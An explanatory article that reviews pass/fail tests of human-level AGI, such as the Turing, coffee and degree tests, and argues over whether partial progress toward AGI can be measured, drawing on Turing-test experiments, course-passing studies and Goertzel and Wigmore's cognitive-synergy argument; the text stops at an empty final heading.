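# Measuring partial progress toward human-level AGI with competency tests in defined scenarios

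## What pass/fail tests of human-level AI can and cannot show

Human-level artificial general intelligence (human-level AGI) would be an artificial system with roughly the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. Since 1950 researchers have proposed various tests for recognising such a system. The best known is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It is an end test, meaning that it has two outcomes and a pass would show that human-level AGI has arrived. A partial-progress measure should instead show how far a system still is from human-level AGI. Researchers have found end tests fairly easy to think up but partial-progress measures much harder, and some doubt that a good partial-progress measure can exist.

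Nobody has settled which people define the human level or whether it includes physical skill. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

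Human-level AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, a system for one kind of task that cannot carry its skill to others unless people rebuild it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap by twelve researchers, takes its examples of narrow AI from IBM. Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011 but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any American frequent flier could have answered. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson's technology and score new data by hand to use it in insurance or call-centre work. The roadmap compares this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever a new kind of task comes up.

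### The main end tests

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, partly to avoid having to define intelligence. A judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The test has many versions. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the one behind the Loebner Prize, for which Hugh Loebner put up $100,000 in 1990. To win, a program would have had to fool about half the judges in an unrestricted 30-minute conversation that included sound and images.

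Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Nilsson later listed sample jobs in his lecture slides, among them receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and computer programmer. He required only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that they actually take them over, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI's essay proposes running the test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. If the list is long, this version of the test demands more than any one person can do.

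The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not seen before. Researchers turned his prediction into a test. In a draft of the roadmap paper, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) thought the test demanding enough to serve as a Turing test for robots, although most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably after a little practice.

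Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who worked on the integrated system OpenCog, proposed the robot college student test. A robot enrols at a human university, takes classes the same way as the other students, and counts as an AGI if it gets its degree.

MIRI's essay ranks the four tests in apparent order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the degree test and the employment test. That order may be based too much on what people find difficult. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. A machine might well earn the marks for a degree before it can find the coffee in a stranger's cupboard.

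### What a pass proves and what a fail leaves open

The more abilities an end test requires at once, the more a pass can show. To make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot needs vision, speech, planning and careful handling of objects, and it has to coordinate them all. But a pass would be strong evidence of general ability only if a machine could not do the task without it.

Chess is the standard example of a test that a machine passed without coming close to human-level AI. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence "within an ace". Deep Blue then reached that strength with methods that did not carry over to other tasks. Newell's group had allowed for this, writing that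 there might be a trick that was supremely effective but as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. MIRI's essay makes a similar point about Google's early driverless car, which relied on precise maps of nearly every road, a shortcut that an AI researcher of the 1960s might not have foreseen.

Researchers disagree about which current tests of human-level AI a narrow, purpose-built system could pass. The 2011 draft of the roadmap describes the coffee test as extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build general learning skills. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), from June of the same year, lists the coffee test among practical tests that many AGI researchers would expect a purpose-built system to pass without much progress towards AGI. Goertzel is an author of both texts.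 No one has a theory that would settle the question, and he and Wigmore concede that the only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time.

A fail is even less informative. Suppose a robot finds the kitchen, talks politely to the householder and locates the coffee, but cannot work out an unfamiliar percolator. It gets the same result as a robot vacuum cleaner that never gets past the front door. More generally, if a task needs ten abilities, a system with nine scores the same as a system with none. The result also does not show which ability is missing or how hard it would be to add.

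In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) reviews proposed tests and describes the practical drawbacks of pass/fail results. Such a test cannot rank two systems of similar ability if both fail, and a bare "fail" gives a developer very little to work with. McPherson also objects that success at a single task cannot show whether a system would adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, so a pass is limited evidence too. His complaint that such tests lack any scale is unfair to Nilsson, however. By McPherson's own account, Nilsson's employment test yields the percentage of all jobs that machines can do, which is a rough measure of partial progress. Other end tests also produce fractions, such as the share of judges fooled or courses passed, but it takes further argument to treat these as measures of distance from human-level AI.

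### Why people want to measure partial progress

The people who build AI systems have the most direct need for tests of partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted a rigorous test of their intermediate progress, both to convince sceptics, funders and possible collaborators and for their own understanding. A research group that may be decades from its goal needs some way to tell a promising approach from a dead end.

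A second motive is comparison between groups. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2009) described evaluation in the field as weak, with few comparisons and no shared procedures or testbeds, so it was difficult to say when anyone had made progress. The Turing test did not help, because it had no graded series of challenges and none of the major projects aimed at human-level intelligence used it. The roadmap called the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest impediment to the field.

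Governments have their own reasons to measure partial progress. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter from a project on AI and skills, singles out the future of work and education as areas where evaluating AI has enormous implications. A ministry that plans training courses needs to know which abilities machines have now and which they are close to having, well before any machine passes the employment test.

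Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", and OpenAI spoke in 2024 of the "path to AGI". Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and rated ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging AGI". Scientific American reported that their paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Without those details, outsiders cannot check the rating.

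Two measurements from late 2025 show how much depends on such details. Rio Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) built synthetic occupational exams, similar to the vocational exams in MIRI's essay, and gave them to 13 models. The leading models had median scores of 65 to 79 per cent, and the average rose from 40.5 per cent for models released in 2024 to 66 per cent for those released in 2025. The exams covered only 149 tasks, about 7 per cent of the total, all of which needed text and no tools. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported on a trial by the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, in which AI systems took on whole freelance projects in fields such as game development and data analysis. Judges found 2.5 per cent of the best system's work acceptable to a reasonable client. Newer systems have since overtaken those in both studies.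 But both results concern paid work and date from within weeks of each other, and someone could have used the first to claim that machines were most of the way to human-level AI, or the second to claim that they had hardly started.

### Where a threshold is the better tool

Some decisions have only two outcomes. A licensing office must grant a driver a licence or refuse it, however close the candidate is to competence, and a law on AGI would likewise have to apply to a given system or not. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is close to Nilsson's test with the pass mark set at "most". Anyone who attaches a duty or a right to the arrival of AGI needs a pass mark of this sort, which a table of scores does not provide.

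Pass/fail tests also require less theory. The judge in Turing's test doesn't need an account of what intelligence consists of, but anyone who wants to score its parts separately must first decide what the parts are. The roadmap describes human intelligence as so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system is practically impossible, and adopts Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work as the best that researchers could agree on at that stage.

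The pass/fail threshold is less clear than it may seem, though. The Loebner organisers had not set exact conditions for the main prize and did not plan to until a program had won a smaller one. McPherson found that none of the pass/fail proposals he reviewed gave full rules or a full description of the test environment, and that nearly all left the verdict to human judges. A regulator who wanted to use the coffee test would first have to write most of its rules and test conditions.

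### How the question took shape, 2008 to 2014

The term AGI spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who felt that their field had given up its original aim to work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thought the label was unfair to other AI researchers and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later contributed to machine intelligence. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, the AGI researchers started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

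Evaluation came up almost at once. Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, wrote that September that it is "not so hard to tell when you've achieved human-level AGI", while judging incremental progress is a much subtler matter. A month later John Laird and Pat Langley brought researchers together in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for a workshop on the evaluation of human-level systems, and a second meeting followed in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. The Ann Arbor group deliberately stopped short of proposing tests. They set out why testing was hard:

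- No single task or domain defines human-level intelligence. Even within chess, a system with real competence should be able to teach the game, comment on it and play variants.
- When many capabilities interact, it is difficult to tell which part of a system produced a given behaviour. Good performance may reflect knowledge that clever engineers put in by hand.
- Human-level intelligence involves learning over weeks and months, and trials of that length are very difficult to run and repeat.

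The next meeting, the AGI Roadmap Workshop held in October 2009 at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, had the more ambitious goal of finding tasks and environments that would exercise the whole range of abilities. Participants had sent in proposals beforehand, and the group arranged them by stage of human development, from birth to adulthood. Laird and Robert Wray had warned that a system that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not be extendable to the others. If they are right, counting the requirements met can make a design that cannot be extended look closer to AGI than it is. The group left this second problem to individual projects.

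The roadmap appeared in *AI Magazine* in spring 2012, with seven scenarios as milestones. The draft had acknowledged that it gave no rigorous way to state progress as a percentage. By then Goertzel and Wigmore had suggested that the difficulty might lie in the nature of general intelligence rather than in test designers' lack of ingenuity. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) ended up close to his position six years earlier. He concluded that metrics for the achievement of human-level AGI "may be relatively straightforward", while metrics for partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic".

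### Five terms of measurement

Most later attempts to measure partial progress are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply to different systems. For example, one proposal in McPherson's review uses mathematics problems from a primary-school olympiad.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If a program solves the olympiad problems by matching them to stock templates, its score is a poor measure of mathematical reasoning. Tests designed for people are especially prone to this problem when machines take them. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that their designers assume every test taker has the basic features of human intelligence. For example, Goertzel wrote in the discussion under his 2011 post that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, while the narrow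 programs that solved such analogies reasonably well could do nothing else useful.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI. Saying an AI is "better than humans" at the olympiad problems means little unless we know whether the humans were ten-year-olds or mathematics teachers, and how long they had.

A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. If last year's olympiad problems and their solutions were on a website that the developers used for training, the system may reproduce the answers without solving the problems. Mitchell raises this worry about the SAT and the bar exam, which she thinks fail to distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly.

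The harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, manages its memory and tools, and carries out its actions. The same model can get quite different scores on olympiad problems depending on whether the harness allows a calculator and three attempts at each problem or only a single attempt with no tools.

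## Checking a claim that a system is halfway there: judges fooled and courses passed

The share of judges a chatbot fools in a Turing test and the share of courses a program passes in a degree measure different things, so "halfway to human-level AI" would mean something different in each case. All the judges set the machine the same task, passing for a person, so the share it fools estimates how often it succeeds at that task. Courses set many different tasks, and the share passed shows how many of them the machine can do.

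### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Turing set no fixed pass mark for his test, though contest organisers have given it as 30 per cent of judges fooled. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine's target is therefore the interrogators' error rate with human players. If interrogators confuse the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, the machine has to cause about 40 errors in 100 games, but if they do so in only 15, it has to cause only about 15.

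The 30 per cent comes from a forecast later in the same paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He also considered trying the game on the computers of his day, with several interrogators and statistics on how often they were right. He set the idea aside because he wanted to know whether any imaginable computer could do well, and the scores of existing machines did not matter much to that question.

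### The contests of 2008 and 2014

The Loebner Prize contest of October 2008, held at the University of Reading in England, is an early case of people treating the fraction of judges fooled as a measure of how close a program is to passing. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award*, five programs faced 12 judges, and the winner, Elbot, convinced three of them that they could be texting with a human. One of the hosts said that two of the machines had come "very close to passing". If the pass mark is 30 per cent, that is true of Elbot, which needed one more judge. But each of the 12 judges counts for more than eight percentage points, so almost any decent result is close to the mark.

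Six years later, the organisers of another contest announced a pass in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). They said a program called Eugene Goostman had beaten the 30 per cent mark by convincing 10 of 30 judges (33 per cent) that it was human. Each judge held five rounds of five minutes, one for each competing program, and talked to the program and a human at the same time.

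Ten out of 30 is weak evidence for any particular success rate. The exact 95 per cent interval, meaning the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 17 to 53 per cent. For Elbot's three out of 12, it runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. If the 2014 judges had to name one of each pair as the human, guessing would have made them wrong about half the time. Eugene Goostman's result is therefore consistent with a program that judges usually see through and, just barely, with one they cannot tell from a person.

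The program also had an easier task because it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the criticism that this character masked odd responses. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, had said something similar in the University of Reading announcement, explaining that a boy of that age can claim to know anything and nobody is surprised when he doesn't. The tactic was clever, but it worked by lowering what the judges expected of a human.

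### When half is a full pass

Turing tests come in two main formats, and a score of 50 per cent means something different in each. In the paired format, a judge talks to a human and a machine side by side and decides which is the human. If the judge can't tell them apart and has to guess, the machine wins half the time, so 50 per cent is complete success. In the one-to-one format, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. Here 50 per cent has no fixed meaning, because the score depends on how suspicious the judges are. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* describes the 2008 contest, which used one-to-one conversations in the preliminary round and pairs in the final.

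The early experiments with GPT-4 were one-to-one. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts a public online test in which judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human in 49.7 per cent of games. Judges recognised real people as human only 66 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 fell 16 points short of the human rate. Its score was therefore neither a halfway point nor a pass, though a score near 50 per cent would look like a pass in the paired format.

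A later controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), produced similar numbers. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The claim in the experiment's title holds up if GPT-4's score should be compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but if it should be compared with the score for real people, judges did detect a difference.

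Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, accept that the paired format supports a stronger conclusion, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. A judge with only one partner has to rely on their idea of how people chat, and may mistakenly call every partner human. In earlier paired tests with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

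A simple statistical model shows roughly how scores in the two formats relate. Suppose that every partner leaves the judge with an impression of how human they seem, and that these impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for people and machines. In a one-to-one test the judge answers "human" if the impression clears some threshold. In a paired test the judge picks whichever partner made the more human impression. If judges accept a share *h* of people and a share *m* of machines one-to-one, the machine's expected win rate in pairs is

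Φ[(z(*m*) − z(*h*)) / √2]

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations and Φ turns it back. When *m* equals *h* the result is 50 per cent, however strict the judges are. With 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people, it comes to about 41 per cent. ELIZA's 22 per cent becomes about 20 per cent, close to the 23 and 17 per cent that Jones and Bergen later measured for it in pairs. The model is crude, but it helps to explain why a program can fool more than half its judges in one format and still lose most of its games in the other.

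The paired scale is also odd above 50 per cent. If a machine won every game, the judges would be separating it from the person every time and only mislabelling the two. On a strict reading of "indistinguishable", a score of 73 per cent is therefore as bad as one of 27. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine that seems more human than most of them need not have failed. That is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether judges can tell the two apart to which is more convincing.

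### The same model with and without a persona

The clearest evidence that the share of judges a system fools doesn't measure its distance from human-level AGI comes from an experiment in which Jones and Bergen changed only the instructions. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

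GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions that human players received. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o with the basic prompt were included as weaker systems for comparison.

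| Machine player | Wins against undergraduates' judgement | Wins against Prolific judges | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Someone who treats a 50 per cent win rate as the goal could say that GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt was 72 per cent of the way there. But the same model went well past 50 per cent when told to act like a shy young person who uses slang, so closing the gap required only a different prompt. The win rate also depended on the judges. LLaMa-3.1 with the same persona won 45 per cent of its games against students and 65 per cent against Prolific workers. The researchers suspect that the students did better because they could ask each other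 about campus life.

Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the pass, since every AI system needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model permanently. They do take the failures with the basic prompt as a sign that the models could not work out for themselves what makes someone seem human. Bergen makes the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how.

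A test in Finland this year suggests that newer models may need less help with this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that their human participants received and asked it to write a role prompt for a machine player. They then used the prompt in 36 paired games in Finnish. They had expected the judges to win, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

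The Finnish study shows why anyone checking such claims should consider sample size. The researchers counted it as a pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but a small study is less likely to find a difference even when there is one. On their accuracy scale, −1 means every judge was wrong, 0 is chance and 1 means every judge was right. The judges scored 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the result is compatible with judges being right as much as 68 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen dealt with the same problem by including ELIZA, which their judges caught in more than three-quarters of games, showing that they could spot a weak imitator.

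Longer conversations made less difference than one might expect. Jones and Bergen repeated the paired test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific participants. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt. LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. It is now hard to argue that machines can't pass for a human stranger in a short text chat.

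But this ability may have little to do with general intelligence. In the table, ELIZA does about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write software and ELIZA can do little more than turn the judge's words into questions. Many judges who chose ELIZA reasoned that no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the best signs of a human, so a model that learns more may have to hide it. Turing foresaw this. In his sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds over a sum and gets it wrong by 100.

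Free conversation is also difficult to use as a measure of progress because, as Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) point out in *I-athlon*, nobody knows how much weight each success or failure in it should carry. A judge may overlook three good answers and decide based on a missing comma. The share of judges fooled doesn't show what each verdict was based on.

### What passing a course involves

A degree looks more promising, since it tests many subjects and universities already publish the rules for earning one. But the best-known experiments with AI on university courses were much narrower than Goertzel's robot college student test.

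In *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), Borges, Foroutan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models assessment questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. GPT-4, the better of the two, answered 65.8 per cent correctly on average. The researchers tried eight ways of prompting, and for 85.1 per cent of the questions at least one of them produced a correct answer. But a student in an exam hands in only one answer, and would have to know which of the eight to choose. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer results can contain the same gap between how often a model answers correctly on average and how often it does so at least once in several attempts.

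In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam and Ornik (2025) had ChatGPT complete 115 pieces of work from an entire semester-long undergraduate course in control systems. They used it as a student might who wanted to make as little effort as possible. ChatGPT earned 82.24 per cent, a B, against a class average of 84.85 per cent. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects.

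Both studies show that a language model can do much of the written work in an engineering course, but they provide less evidence about whether it could be a student. To meet Goertzel's criteria, a robot would have to find the lecture hall, follow a lecturer who points at things, remember what it heard three months earlier, handle laboratory equipment and divide work with classmates. In the experiments, people did most of this for the model by selecting the material and giving it to the model.

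Even an official pass can hide such gaps. Suppose a course gives 60 per cent of its marks for the exam, 20 per cent for laboratory work and 20 per cent for a group project, and sets the pass mark at 50 per cent. A system that scores 90 per cent in the exam and nothing in the other two parts gets 54 per cent overall and passes. If every course in the degree follows this scheme, the system can pass all of them without doing any laboratory or group work.

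It also matters when the system learned the material. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at one moment from the rate at which that ability grows with experience, and considers the rate closer to what people mean by intelligence. A single score indicates something about both in people, who start from similar places, but not in computers, since a system with a high score may be unable to learn anything further.

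A student who passes the final exam of a degree course has probably learned something during the course, because few students could pass on the first day. A language model may know most of the syllabus before the first lecture. If it scores 82 per cent on both the first day and the last, the result reflects what it already knew and is no evidence that it can learn. Anyone checking a claim that a system has passed a course should ask for its first-day score.

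### Two systems with 20 courses each

Now suppose the tests are sound and every pass reflects a real ability. A degree consists of 40 courses, and two systems have each passed 20 of them.

System A fails the remaining 20 courses because they all build on earlier weeks, and it cannot remember anything from one week to the next. System B has a good memory but lacks ten other abilities, such as reading circuit diagrams, handling glassware and negotiating with a project group. Each course it fails requires two of those ten.

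System A's score may stay at 20 courses for years, however hard its developers work, and then jump to 40 if they manage to add long-term memory. Suppose the developers of System B have added five of its ten missing abilities. A remaining course becomes passable only if both of the abilities it requires are among those five. Ten abilities form 45 pairs, and 10 of those pairs lie within any given five. If the 20 remaining courses are spread evenly over the pairs, about 4 become passable. Adding half of the missing abilities therefore lets System B pass only about a fifth of the remaining courses, for a total of about 24 out of 40.

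This doesn't show which system is closer to the degree. Long-term memory might take twenty years to develop, while the ten abilities System B lacks might take six months each. Or a single good idea next year might be enough to solve memory. A score of 20 out of 40 isn't enough to compare the two distances, because it doesn't include what each system is missing or how hard that is to build.

### When a percentage of items would be a percentage of distance

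The example points to a more general argument, which applies to any list of courses, jobs or test questions. If a system passes half the items, it is halfway to human-level AGI only if three things are true:

1. The items are a fair sample of what human-level AGI requires.
2. The items it has yet to pass are, taken together, as hard to add as those it has already passed.
3. It cannot pass items by shortcuts that contribute nothing to general ability.

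A degree is not a fair sample of human abilities because universities, like the designers of other tests for people, assume that students have basic abilities and don't test them. A system's score can also change just because the syllabus does. If the university drops ten of the courses that System A fails, the system's score rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

The items are also unlikely to be equally difficult, because developers have every reason to start with the easiest ones. The remaining items are then harder than average, so the score overstates the system's progress. The score can also understate progress, as with System A, where one advance is enough to pass all the remaining items. These errors may cancel out, but anyone who claims that a system is halfway there needs to give a reason to think they do.

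In the discussion below his post with Wigmore, Goertzel gave the Loebner Prize as an example of a test that invites shortcuts. He thought that programs made moderate progress on it by gaming the test, that dramatic progress was very hard, and that there might be no feasible route from one to the other. If so, a program that goes from fooling no judges to fooling a quarter of them may be no closer to human-level AGI, because its developers would have to discard the tricks that fooled those judges before they could start on the real problem. The same may be true of a system that passes a course because its training data included the exam questions.

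A longer list would make the percentage of items passed more precise, but it wouldn't ensure that the percentage measures distance. With 4,000 items in place of 40, chance matters less and a single odd course can hardly affect the result. But if the untested abilities are the hard ones, or the remaining items take ten times as much work as the earlier ones, a system that passes 50 per cent of the items is still not halfway there. The conditions also assume that abilities can be added one by one. Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that in a general system they work properly only in combination, which would make the halfway point even harder to locate.

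### What the fractions are still good for

Someone who runs these tests might object that a score can be informative without measuring the distance to human-level AGI. If two systems take the same test under the same conditions and one does clearly better, it is better at that test. Wang gives the theoretical basis for this, which is that things can be comparable without a natural unit of measurement. It can therefore make sense to call one system more intelligent than another without being able to say by how much.

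In the five-minute paired test, GPT-4.5 with a persona was clearly better at imitating people than ELIZA, and accepting that result doesn't require a theory of general intelligence. A research group can repeat the test every year to find out whether its system is improving at it. The share of courses passed is also useful to a university that wants to know which of its assessments a chatbot can pass, because the university is asking about its courses, not about human-level AGI.

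However, the ranking holds only under fixed conditions. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, but GPT-5's judges had 15 minutes instead of five, so the lower rate does not show that it is the worse imitator. LLaMa-3.1 played under both time limits with the same kind of prompt, and its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at 15. The longer time limit may also explain some of the drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

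Even under identical conditions, course results may not show which of two systems is ahead. If one system passes every course that another passes and five more, it is ahead on that syllabus. If each passes 20 courses that the other fails, their totals are equal, and which one is ahead depends on how much each course counts. Wang expects comparisons between versions of his own AI system to yield only a partial order, in which some pairs have no winner. A list of the courses each system failed would be more useful to the developers of two such systems than the score they share.

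## Deciding whether partial progress can be measured at all

A list of failed courses helps developers only if adding a missing ability soon produces a pass somewhere. In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore gave a reason to doubt that it would, arguing that a half-built general intelligence may do worse on every test than a simple program written for that test. If they are right, test results can't distinguish a promising unfinished system from a failed one, however good the test is.

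### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the concept of trickiness. A high-level property of a system is tricky if small details of the system's construction decide whether the property appears at all. The hypothesis is that general intelligence is tricky for any system with limited computing power. A system with unlimited computing power wouldn't need a delicate design, because it could try every possible program until one worked.

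One reason partial progress might be hard to measure is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level AGI arises only when several components work together. In Goertzel's OpenCog, for instance, these components are several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. In the post's hypothetical design with ten critical components, the system reaches human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and may be able to do hardly anything with six or seven.

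Cognitive synergy would make early progress hard to see, but the argument needs a stronger premise, which the post calls tricky cognitive synergy. This premise is that for any task and any six of the ten components, some much simpler system does the task better than those six do without the other four. Goertzel and Wigmore suggest two reasons this might be true. Components that must cooperate may be harder to build than stand-alone ones, and they may also need to be more complicated, since each must deal with the others as well as with its own problem. Both reasons matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process into the whole system tended to take more work than preparing a similar process for use on its own.

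Suppose a funder chooses story comprehension as the test of partial progress. By the premise, some simpler special-purpose program beats the six-component system, so the team that has built six of the ten components loses to a team that has built none of them. Because the premise covers every task, including video games and coffee-making, every intermediate test favours narrow AI. The post offers this as a plausible explanation and says that it is not a proof.

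### Ten components in numbers

A toy model shows how much depends on the way the components combine. Give each component an effectiveness between 0 (missing) and 1 (fully working), written c₁ to c₁₀. If the components contribute independently, overall ability might be their average. If each one depends on all the others, it might be closer to their product:

average = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀) / 10

product = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀

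| State of the ten components | Ability as average | Ability as product |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fully working, two missing | 80% | 0% |
| Eight fully working, two half effective | 90% | 25% |
| All ten 90% effective | 90% | 35% |
| All ten 50% effective | 50% | 0.1% |
| All ten 99% effective | 99% | 90% |

With the average, eight components out of ten give 80 per cent of the ability. With the product they give nothing, and so would nine. Even ten components that each work 90 per cent as well as they should produce only about a third of the full ability. To reach half of it, each component has to be about 93 per cent effective, so most of the visible improvement comes at the very end. (An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make steady progress look just as sudden.)

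This is only a toy model, since nobody has a list of ten components or a unit for their effectiveness, and nobody has shown that they multiply. The product also makes a system with eight components useless, while the post describes such a system as badly impaired. In a gentler version, each missing component would cut ability to 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A system with eight components would then have 9 per cent of full ability, and one with six would have less than 1 per cent, which is closer to what Goertzel and Wigmore describe.

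The model also implies that cognitive synergy makes early progress hard to detect, but not unmeasurable. If ten components improve from 90 to 95 per cent, the product rises from 35 to 60 per cent, which a test could detect. The stronger conclusion, that partial progress cannot be measured, depends on special-purpose programs outscoring the unfinished system, and neither formula includes those programs.

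Testing patients with brain injuries offers a partial comparison. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, wrote in the comments that psychologists can reliably measure whether a patient has trouble planning. But planning uses several processes at once, so it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would isolate the processes better, but narrow AI is also most likely to solve those tasks.

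### Many tests in place of one

On a mailing list for AGI researchers, Russell Wallace objected that a single test would not be much use because general intelligence means performing well at many different tasks. He argued that the only fairly reliable measure would be a compound test made up of many such tasks.

Wallace's reply shows a gap in the argument, since a simple program may exist for each task without there being one simple program for all of them. Goertzel answered a similar suggestion by pointing out that someone could combine the separate programs. If the score is an average over narrow tasks, this "grab-bag of specialized programs" will beat a general system until the general system is rather advanced.

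That answer works only when the builders know the tasks beforehand and have the resources to write a program for each. Ten announced tasks need at most ten programs, but for ten thousand, building a single system that learns may take less work. If nobody has announced the tasks, the builders can't collect programs for them in advance. Tim Tyler's proposal on the mailing list is a step towards tests of this kind. He wanted a machine to generate the tests in large numbers, and pointed to work by the AI researcher Shane Legg.

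Goertzel replied that a generator has to draw its tests from some distribution, and that different distributions will rank different systems first. Suppose one system scores 90 per cent on language tasks and 30 on navigation, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first leads by 60 to 55. If navigation makes up 70 per cent of the tests, the second leads by 57 to 48. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking, but, as with the lists of courses passed, it arises only when each system is better than the other at something. The choice of weights therefore limits what a compound test can show, but partial progress can still be measured.

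### A learning history

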